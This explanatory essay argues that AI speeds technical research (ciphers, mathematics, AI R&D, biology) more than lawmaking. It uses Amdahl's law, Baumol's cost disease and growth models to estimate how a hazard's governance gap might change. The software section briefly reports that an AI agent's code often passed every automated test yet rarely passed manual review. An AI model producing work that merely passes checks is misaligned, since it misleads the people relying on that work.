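# Uneven speedup: why AI accelerates technical research more than lawmaking, and how to judge the effect on new hazards

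## The claim, and the steps of research and lawmaking it compares

Artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up some kinds of technical research, especially those in which a computer or a quick experiment can check each attempt. It speeds up lawmaking much less, because lawmaking has to wait for committee time, votes, public comment, elections and the consent of other governments. People who study technology policy worry that a new hazard might become usable years earlier than it otherwise would, while the law on it takes effect no sooner. Examples include a new pathogen, a new toxic chemical or a way of breaking a widely used cipher (a method of scrambling data so that only the holder of a key can read it).

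The strongest version of the claim is that AI will compress decades of technical progress into a few years, while legislatures and treaty conferences keep working at roughly their present speed. The number of dangerous techniques not covered by any binding rule would therefore grow, and they would stay uncovered for longer.

### Asymmetric acceleration

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give a full version of the argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They think AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. By their estimate, the research effort of AI systems grows about 25-fold a year, because the hardware available to run models grows about 2.5-fold and the efficiency of running them about tenfold. This growth adds little to total research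 effort while AI does little of the work. But if human and AI research effort were equal and the trend held, the total would be about thirteen times as large a year later. How much of the extra effort turns into finished results depends on the steps that more thinking cannot shorten. Amdahl's law, a formula for the overall speedup of a partly accelerated process, describes this limit.

To convey the pace, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. On this timeline, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations,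 wrote afterwards that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been different and far riskier.

If everything sped up tenfold, including human thought, the same events would just happen sooner. Compressing a century into a decade is dangerous because Kennedy would still think at normal speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this asymmetric acceleration. Speeding up technology alone is like slowing down whatever doesn't speed up with it, so their second thought experiment keeps the century at full length but has everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

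Fixed schedules add to the delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which must announce an advisory committee meeting at least fifteen days ahead. The key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly partly because of that requirement, though the notice period accounts for at most about half of the month.

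The comparison with slowing down holds for the ratio of technological change to lawmaking, but not for calendar time. Suppose a rule takes four years to make and technology moves ten times faster than before. Technology then goes through forty years' worth of change, at the old pace, before the rule binds, but people still live with the unregulated hazard for four years. MacAskill and Moorhouse say faster progress would bring distinctive difficulties, but they don't claim it would be worse overall, and they say AI advisers might help decision-makers a good deal.

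### The pacing problem

The worry that technology changes faster than the law that governs it is older than modern AI. Legal scholars call this the pacing problem. Much of the current discussion goes back to the Pacing Project at Arizona State University and the book it produced, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert.

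In that book the law professor Gary Marchant observed that several technologies, including computing power and DNA sequencing, were improving exponentially, while legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower to react than they had been a few decades earlier. In one example, on air pollution, the US Congress tied the duties of polluted areas to the ozone standard then in force, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to revise that standard periodically. Once the agency did so, enforcing the duties as written would have been absurd.

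The ozone case shows that a rule can exist and still be out of date. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further, saying that a slow rule may assume "a world that no longer exists" by the time it takes effect. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, gives a recent example. Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when a model answers, which such a threshold does not count. The report also contrasts AI capabilities, which improve from month to month, with major legislation, which typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

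The bioethicist Wendell Wallach said in a 2018 article in The Bridge that "there has always been a pacing problem." The article also mentions a similar idea, Larry Downes's "Law of Disruption" (2009). If Wallach is right, a gap between technology and law is not new, and the case for alarm has to rest on what AI changes.

The main change is in the supply of researchers. Training a scientist takes decades, whereas a company can copy an AI system and run the copies in parallel. AI systems can also help build their successors. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, cites Anthropic's report that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26 percent of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. The paper warns that this feedback loop could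 bring dangers such as AI-enabled pandemics faster than society can adapt to them. The 26 percent figure is weaker evidence about laboratory biology, because most AI research happens on computers.

### From hypothesis to usable result

Researchers propose a technique, test it, see how it fails, revise it and test it again until it is good enough to use. The total time depends on how many rounds this takes and how long each one lasts.

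For a cipher, a round of research may mean running a program against a deliberately weakened version and reading the output. For a chemical or a pathogen, someone has to obtain materials, run a physical experiment and wait. So MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the biggest speedups in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. Considering research speed alone, the claim is therefore stronger for broken ciphers than for pathogens.

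A research team with money, equipment and any safety approvals it needs can usually start its next round of work as soon as it finishes the last, whereas lawmakers have to wait for someone else to agree at nearly every stage.

### From first draft to binding law

A US statute starts as a bill introduced by a member of the House of Representatives or the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual path from there. The bill goes to a committee, whose chair decides whether to take it up. The committee may hold hearings. It then considers amendments in a session called a markup and votes on whether to report the bill to the full chamber. In the House, majority-party leaders largely decide which bills reach the floor. In the Senate, a bill normally needs either the consent of every senator or votes by three-fifths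 of senators, usually 60, to limit debate. Both chambers must pass identical text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If the two-year Congress ends before this process is finished, the bill lapses and its supporters must start again.

The fixed periods in this procedure are short. Senators who file a motion to limit debate wait two days of session before voting on it, and the House's streamlined procedure allows 40 minutes of debate. A slow bill probably spends most of its time waiting because somebody with the power to move it has chosen not to or has had other bills to deal with.

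**A US agency rule** starts from a statute that already gives the agency power to make binding regulations on the subject. The agency drafts a rule, publishes it, takes public comments, revises the draft and publishes a final version, a process lawyers call notice and comment. Opponents can then challenge the rule in court, and if they win, the agency may have to repeat earlier stages. Marchant and colleagues include a chapter on shortcuts, one of which is direct final rulemaking. The agency skips the usual comment stage but must withdraw the rule if it receives any adverse comment. This suits small corrections but would rarely work when an industry had money at stake.

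**An EU law** begins with a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, each adopt a position, and negotiators from the three bodies then work out a common text in meetings called trilogues. Technology can change a lot in the meantime, as Tekla Emborg recounts in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023). The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, dealt with systems designed for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. By the last weeks of the trilogue in December 2023, ChatGPT had come out and the negotiators were fighting over how to treat such models. For quicker changes, a law may authorise the Commission to amend its "non-essential elements" by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

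**A treaty** needs two rounds of agreement. Governments negotiate and adopt a text, and each state then decides whether to ratify it, or formally consent to be bound. In the United States, ratification requires the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, according to the Congressional Research Service. The treaty's text sets the conditions for its entry into force, usually a certain number of ratifications. The treaty binds only the states that have joined, which may not include the country where a hazard is most likely to emerge.

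### Where the clock starts and stops

A hazard, for the purpose of measuring any of this, is a new technical means of causing large-scale harm, and its clock starts on the date someone could use it. The governance gap is the time from that date until a binding rule on the hazard takes effect. Lawmaking time runs from the first formal step on the rule to the day the rule binds. The two are related by simple addition:

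governance gap = wait before the first formal step + lawmaking time

The wait can be negative, because lawmakers sometimes act on a warning before the hazard is usable. If an older, broader ban already covers the hazard, there is no gap. Statistics on how long bills take exclude the wait, so they can badly understate how long a hazard goes without a rule.

| Route | Lawmaking time starts | Lawmaking time stops |
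|---|---|---|
| US statute | A member introduces the bill | The statute's duties begin to apply |
| US agency rule | The agency gives notice on its agenda | The final rule takes effect |
| EU law | The Commission publishes its proposal | The relevant articles begin to apply |
| Treaty | Governments agree a negotiating mandate | The treaty enters into force for the state in question |

The measured length of lawmaking depends a good deal on the stopping date. The AI Act took less than three years from the Commission's proposal to the end of the trilogue. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) lists when the Act's duties apply, as amended in 2026. Most apply from August 2026, but the main duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 for one group and August 2028 for another. Counting from the proposal to the last of these dates gives about seven years. Liu's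 own measure of governance lag can stop much earlier, when an authority opens a formal regulatory review, and by then work on an agency rule may have barely started.

Starting dates cause more trouble. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, recalls that Svante Arrhenius first estimated the warming from human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus and ninety-four years before the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Counting from the consensus instead of from Arrhenius reduces ninety-four years to about fourteen. (The report was a scientific assessment and bound nobody, so neither figure is a governance gap.)

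An invented case shows how the choice of starting point can change a conclusion about AI. A mathematician publishes a theoretical weakness in a cipher in 2030. Someone has a working attack by 2034, the first known theft follows in 2037, a legislator introduces a bill in 2038 and the law takes effect in 2041. The delay is eleven years from the publication, seven from the working attack and four from the theft, while lawmaking takes three. If AI cuts the time between publication and attack from four years to one, and the later intervals stay the same, the delay falls to eight years counted from publication but remains seven counted from the working attack.

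Exposure to harm should be judged from when a hazard becomes usable, but that date is often hard to establish. If whoever finds a working attack keeps it secret, outsiders will date the hazard too late and underestimate the gap. Lawmakers also have a reason to wait. Liu connects the pacing problem to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to shape before anyone fully knows its consequences, and hard to control once they are visible and the technology is deeply embedded.

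### Three statements that need separate evidence

The claim combines three statements:

1. AI speeds up research that leads to hazards.
2. AI does not speed up lawmaking to a similar degree.
3. The governance gap therefore widens.

Showing that AI speeds up research requires comparing how long it takes to reach a finished result with and without AI, in the field the hazard comes from. Faster programming is some evidence of faster work on ciphers, but only weak evidence of faster work on growing a virus.

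Whether lawmaking stays slow with AI depends on how much of the time is spent on drafting and analysis, which AI might shorten, and how much is spent waiting for people to agree. Evidence that lawmaking takes years doesn't settle this, because it shows only the total time.

The other two statements alone do not imply that the gap widens. In the invented cipher case, research became faster and lawmaking still took three years, but the gap stayed at seven years because the theft that prompted the legislature to act also came earlier. The gap would have grown to ten years if the bill had still come in 2038, for example because an election or a crowded agenda fixed the date. The inference therefore also requires a reason why the law's dates would not move when the hazard's date does. Critics of the pacing problem doubt that such a reason holds in general.

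One candidate is congestion. The Congressional Research Service notes that congressional committees already receive far more bills than they can pursue in detail. If AI produces several hazards in the time it used to take for one to appear, the bills addressing them compete for the same hearings and floor time. Lawmakers could then take longer to act on any one of them, even if each bill moved as fast as before once it was under way.

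## How to calculate a speedup when only some steps get faster

An AI system might cut the drafting of a bill from weeks to an afternoon but have little effect on when the bill becomes law. In a laboratory, it might design an experiment in minutes, but the cells would still take days to grow. The overall speedup depends on what share of the total time goes to steps that AI can speed up, and how much faster it makes them.

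### Amdahl's law

Suppose a process takes time T. A share p of that time goes to steps that AI can speed up, and AI makes those steps s times faster. The accelerated part shrinks from pT to pT/s, while the rest still takes (1−p)T. The new total is (1−p)T + pT/s, and dividing the old time by the new one gives the overall speedup S:

S = 1 / ((1−p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1−p), which it can never exceed.

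If a process lasts 48 months, p is 0.6 and s is 10, the slow steps still take 19.2 months. The other steps fall from 28.8 months to 2.9, so the whole process takes about 22 months and is 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI made those other steps instant, the process would take about 19 months. If p were 0.9 instead, the process would take about nine months and be 5.3 times as fast.

| Share of time AI can speed up (p) | s = 2 | s = 10 | s = 100 | Ceiling |
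|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Improving AI further soon adds little to the overall speedup when p is low. As p gets close to 1, small errors in estimating it matter more. For example, raising p from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the ceiling on the speedup from ten to twenty. A forecast for a field where AI can do nearly everything therefore depends heavily on the few slow steps that are left.

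The law is named after Gene Amdahl, an IBM computer designer who doubted that linking many processors together would make computers much faster. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), he estimated that 40 percent of the instructions a computer executed went to managing data and had to run in sequence. He made his argument in words, and others later wrote it as a formula. By that formula, a 40 percent share would cap the speedup at 2.5 times. Amdahl thought special-purpose machines might halve the data management but were very unlikely to cut it to a third, and he put the limit on the speedup at five to seven times.

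For lawmaking, p should be a share of calendar time, counting only the time that holds up the next step. Suppose a committee can't hold a hearing for six months, and its staff spend three of those months on an impact assessment. An AI system that finishes the assessment in a day doesn't make the hearing any earlier, so anyone who calculated p from staff hours would wrongly predict a speedup.

### When the list of steps changes

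Amdahl's law assumes a fixed sequence of steps, but lawmakers can sometimes change the sequence. In the 48-month example, once drafting and analysis run ten times faster, making them instantaneous would save less than three more months. But if the 19 months of waiting include two consecutive six-month reviews by different bodies, running both at the same time would save six months without any help from AI.

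Lawmakers can also skip a step, as US agencies do when they issue a direct final rule without the usual comment stage, or replace most of the process by having an agency act under a statute already in force. These changes have drawbacks, since a comment stage lets people object and simultaneous reviews may produce conflicting demands. Still, the 19 months are a minimum only if the procedure stays the same.

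Researchers may have more room than lawmakers to change the steps themselves. A project might need ten rounds, each with one month of design and analysis followed by two months of experiment, for a total of 30 months. Making the design and analysis ten times faster cuts the total to 21 months. By Amdahl's law, it can't fall below 20 months if all ten experiments still take two months each. But if AI also picks better experiments, so that five rounds are enough, the project takes ten and a half months. Replacing some of the remaining experiments with computer simulations would save more time. Good drafting might likewise reduce the rounds of amendment a bill needs, but both chambers would still have to vote on it.

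Research also has slow steps that limit how much it can speed up. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. That limit may not last, because choosing a hypothesis is a mental task that AI could take over. Waiting for an animal to show the long-term effects of a chemical will probably be harder to avoid. Measured speedups in particular fields are better evidence of how much research can speed up than the formula alone.

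*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) raised a different objection to Amdahl, based on three simulations at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. Each ran on 1,024 processors at once, and between 0.4 and 0.8 percent of the work was sequential. For those shares, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of roughly 110 to 200, but Gustafson reported 1,016 to 1,021. His figures were higher because he let the problem grow with the machine. People with a faster computer usually run a more detailed simulation and wait about as long as before.

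If the people running the 48-month process behaved this way, they would still work for 48 months but do 6.4 times as much (0.4 + 0.6 × 10). A laboratory could test many more chemicals, and an agency could analyze a rule far more thoroughly, but the rule would take effect no earlier than before. Amdahl's calculation is the right one for the governance gap on a single hazard, since that gap is a length of time. Gustafson's is more useful for estimating how many hazards a field might find in a given period, and so how many bills might compete for the same hearings.

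### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol argued that when productivity rises in some activities and stagnates in others, the stagnant ones become relatively more expensive and take up a growing share of the economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Coey (2025) illustrates it with an economy that makes only houses and computer code, where consumers always want equal amounts of the two.

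Suppose an economy has 100 workers, 50 who build houses and 50 who write code, and each makes one house or one unit of code a year. Then programmers become ten times as productive. To keep the output of houses and code equal, the economy now needs about 91 builders and 9 programmers, who produce about 91 houses and 91 units of code. Output has risen by 82 percent, which matches Amdahl's law for p = 0.5 and s = 10. Output can't exceed 100 houses a year, however productive the programmers become. A house is now worth ten units of code instead of one, although it takes the same amount of work to build.

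Productivity gains in industry can raise a government's costs. If AI makes toxicologists much more productive in the chemical industry, companies can pay them more, and a regulator has to match those salaries or lose its staff. But much of what lawmaking uses up is time and attention, which don't appear in a budget. An hour of floor time spent on one bill is unavailable to every other bill. If AI raises the number of urgent matters, each hour displaces something more important than it used to. The same is true of the attention of a minister or a committee chair.

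The comparison with Coey's economy is imperfect. In that economy, people move from programming to building, and the number of houses rises from 50 to 91. A richer society could likewise hire more agency scientists and legislative lawyers, but it can't as easily give a legislature more floor time, and two people can't share a committee chair's job the way two builders can share a site.

Baumol's argument is also about cost and output, not delay. A house can become ten times more expensive and still take six months to build. Cost disease is therefore a reason to expect lawmakers' time to become scarcer, but whether a given rule takes longer depends on which bills lawmakers prioritize and how many are waiting.

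### Weak links and economic growth

How much a slow step limits total output depends on whether people can make up for it by doing more of something else. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, as with houses and code, more of one thing can't make up for a shortage of another. When σ is between zero and one, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of one task leaves total output finite. When σ is one or more, an infinite amount of one task makes total output infinite.

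A weak link is a task that is essential and hard to replace. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) traces the idea to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, partly inspired by the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The article suggests that political change could be a weak link in the economy's response to AI.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), combined Baumol's argument with automation and argued that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve." They set σ below one, and in one simulation machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The automated goods become plentiful and cheaper, so their share of the economy settles at around a third. Workers still earn about two-thirds of all income even as the fraction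 of tasks they do shrinks towards zero.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for what happens if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share c of total costs, output is multiplied by:

(1 / (1−c))^(σ / (1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and the formula becomes Amdahl's ceiling with share of cost in place of share of time. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, so by this formula unlimited free software would make GDP only about 2 percent larger.

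The result is very sensitive to σ. According to Conversable Economist's summary of the published version of Jones's essay, replacing all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19 percent. The formula gives that increase when σ is 0.2, but 35 percent when σ is 0.3 and 100 percent when σ is 0.5.

Some evidence suggests that σ is low. Computing power has grown enormously, yet Jones and Tonetti find that the share of US business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. A low elasticity would produce this fall, because extra computing is worth less and less without more of everything else. They also cite estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which range from about 0.3 to 0.7, and treat them as upper bounds on σ. None of this evidence is about lawmaking. Within a single legislative procedure, σ must be close to zero,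 because no amount of drafting makes up for a missing vote. One whole procedure can replace another more easily, for instance when an agency issues a rule on something that would otherwise need a new statute.

Jones and Tonetti's full model also lets automation speed up the discovery of new ideas, which leads to more automation. Jones's slides from May 2026 have the latest figures. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, income per person in 2060 is about 15 percent higher than it would be with steady growth. Jones and Tonetti's earlier figures were 19 percent in their January draft and 13 percent in March. In a faster scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as computers have, and growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040.

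Part of this rests on a weak measurement of how quickly industries automated. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and identify which ones machines were doing in different years. By their March estimate, machine productivity in US private business grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than human productivity. If the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that figure drops to 0.1 points.

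Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that the historical data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too early to show what general-purpose AI can do. It predicts that robots will match people at most economically necessary work by about 2030. Weak links such as energy would remain, but they would mostly not be human labour, so the slow improvement of human workers would no longer hold growth back. On this view, growth reaches at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

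Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model spreads innovation evenly over all tasks, although companies would have strong incentives to work on the bottlenecks. He also suggests treating AI systems as extra workers, who could do some of the tasks now held up for lack of people.

These are good reasons to doubt that research will stay as slow as the model implies. They are weaker for lawmaking, because a legislative vote exists to record the consent of elected representatives, and a machine that could cast votes faster would not replace that consent.

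### Slow growth can hide fast change

Hazards could arrive quickly even if a forecast of only 15 percent extra income by 2060 is right, because measured growth can miss a huge change in one industry. Coey's 2025 essay shows this with a second version of the houses-and-code economy, in which people no longer insist on equal amounts of the two, although neither is a good substitute for the other. As programmers become ever more productive, the amount of code grows enormously, but its price falls even faster, so its share of total spending shrinks towards zero. Measured growth also falls towards zero, despite the transformation in programming. Coey compares this to the economist William Nordhaus's work on lighting, a technology that improved enormously while little of the benefit showed up in GDP.

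A hazard usually comes from one field or a few. If AI transformed the study of ciphers but left house-building unchanged, the national growth rate would barely change, but ciphers would still be broken. The effect on a given hazard therefore depends on p and s in the field that produces it.

Coey adds that people can invent substitutes for a stagnant activity. Baumol's best-known example of a stagnant activity was a live string quartet, and recordings later became a fairly good substitute for it. The more problems slow lawmaking causes, the stronger the incentive to find substitutes for it, such as agency rules or industry standards. Whether these are good enough depends partly on whether the public accepts rules that its representatives never voted on.

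Jones thinks that weak links could delay the benefits of AI and bring some of its dangers forward. A new product has to be designed, manufactured and distributed before it is worth much, whereas an attacker may need to break only one link in a system that other people depend on. His example is an AI system with superhuman software skills that helps someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The argument applies well to a broken cipher, because the systems relying on it are already in place, but less well to a new pathogen, which someone has to design, make and test. A delay at any of those steps slows the attacker too.

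## Estimating how much AI speeds research in a given field

To apply Amdahl's law to a field, an analyst first has to decide what counts as a finished result. This might be a program that recovers keys from a system people use, for a cipher, or a compound that someone has made and tested, for a chemical. The analyst then lists the steps that lead to that result and the calendar time each one adds.

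AI usually speeds up a research step most when it can check quickly and cheaply whether an attempt worked. For example, it might try hundreds of attacks on a weakened cipher overnight. But an animal test that takes three months produces only one result in that time, however many good ideas AI has for the next compound.

Some research steps have slower feedback than they seem to. A language model can propose and rank hypotheses in minutes, but *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) found that automated rankings agree only weakly with expert judgement. For the study, 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. A small model trained on these ratings did up to 27 percent better than the leading models and was about as consistent as human peer reviewers. But it had learned which ideas scientists find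 promising, and finding out whether an idea is true still requires an experiment.

The last step is to measure the speedup, ideally by comparing how long finished results take with and without AI. Companies more often publish measures of activity. For example, Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* tracks how much OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run code by themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on its own researchers, sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs, but the outputs include lines of code changed and experiments run. Both can rise without anyone reaching a result sooner. OpenAI acknowledged in an earlier report, from September, that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its counts of code and experiments.

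### Mathematics and ciphers

A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, as they reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

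A count of solved problems is better evidence about a whole field than one famous proof. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months before the post, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. These are finished results, so the speedup is real and very large. But the count measures how many problems the field solves, not how long each one takes, and the rate may drop once AI has solved the problems that are easiest for it.

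Results that no computer has checked are less certain. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematics, including formal versions of many of the proofs. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the next day the company revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It made further fixes later in the month.

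Researchers can often test an attack on a cipher by computer too. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures, and HAWK's designers then withdrew it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The ratio of those two times, nearly 300, is a poor estimate of the speedup because the reviewers presumably spent only a small part of those two years on HAWK, and because a company is more likely to publish a search that succeeded than one that failed. The case is better evidence that AI can find weaknesses experts have missed than of its average speedup.

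### AI research

AI researchers can test a new model as soon as they have trained it, but the experiments take a lot of computing power. The most detailed attempt to measure how much AI speeds up this work is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

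The public version of the assessment centres on Anthropic's variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. METR estimated that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have sped up progress roughly 1.7 times.

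METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models' scores alone would also fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. The tests also cover only well-specified tasks. Still, a trained model's abilities are much closer to a finished result than the amount of code its developers wrote.

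The researchers themselves may have sped up far more than the results. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling of overall progress:

1. Models improve because of better algorithms and because of more computing power for training. Growth in training compute didn't speed up, so algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast. Cotra assumes two to three times.
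2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour when computing power is fixed. Doubling output then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

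Cotra calls the result very uncertain, but notes that it is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff informally report. That agreement adds little support, because METR's May 2026 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports found the company's staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. If Cotra is roughly right, though, making researchers ten times as productive only doubled the pace of progress, largely because they still had to share a limited supply of computing power.

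OpenAI's November figures measure how often agents finish a task without help. The Rundown AI reports that the estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the rise may have come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate, since their choices changed over those months. Success also varied a lot by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed on 75 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

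How much an AI agent speeds up research depends on its success rate and on how long people take to check its work and redo the failures. Suppose a task takes a person three hours and checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour. At a success rate of 46 percent, the person spends about 2.1 hours per task on average, a speedup of 1.4. The speedup would be about 2.7 at 79 percent and only 1.1 at 25 percent. This assumes that a failed attempt is worthless and that the person has other work to do while the agent runs.

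### Software

Programmers can test code in seconds, but they need much longer to find out whether a program is useful. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to code) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise.

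The two results are compatible. A firm reverses a change that breaks something, but it may keep one that adds little, so a steady reversal rate shows only that the extra code wasn't obviously harmful. Developers with a target to meet may also split their work into smaller changes. A release is closer to a finished result than a code change is. By Amdahl's law, making coding 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by 30 percent if coding had taken a little over a third of the time needed for a release. This calculation is rough because it treats coding activity as a measure of coding speed.

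People may also produce more code because they write more of it for each idea. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, considers a case where coding takes half of people's time and the rest of their work is a strict bottleneck. Even instant coding could then at most double the amount of code. A bigger increase means people have changed how they work, for instance by trying weaker ideas because testing them has become easy.

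Quick automated tests can mislead. In 2025 METR ran an AI agent on a small set of real programming tasks and found that its code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review. Models have improved a great deal since then, but code that passes its tests may still need human review before use.

### Laboratory science

In laboratory science, feedback often comes from living things, and the measured gains are smaller. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, which would make them at most about 1.2 times as productive in a 40-hour week. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble's *The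 Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026).

Amdahl's law would predict a growing backlog if AI speeds up thinking more than testing. Codreanu told Gamble that the kinds of work AI may not yet do well still limit discovery. Scientists also seem to use AI mostly for other kinds of work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists to ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. *How scientists use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026), an analysis of about 207,000 research sessions, found that scientists use AI most where it already performs well. They use it less on the problems they call hardest, according to *AI for Scientific Discovery* (Business Science Daily, 2026).

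The most useful estimates for whole projects come from *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025). The paper splits a biomedical project into nine tasks, eight of them mainly mental work and the ninth running the experiment. It collects 20 reported speedups from 16 publications. Most were either below 3x or very high, above 10x for physical tasks and above 50x for mental ones. From these, the paper takes 2x as a realistic speedup for current AI. For much more advanced systems, it takes the potential speedup to be 25x for physical tasks and 100x for mental ones.

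Their example is a 36-month project with 24 months of mental work, nine months of laboratory work that automation can shorten, and three months of biological waiting that it can't. The table shows how many months the project takes at each speedup.

| | Laboratory work as now | Laboratory work 2× | Laboratory work 25× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental work as now | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Mental work 2× | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
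| Mental work 100× | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

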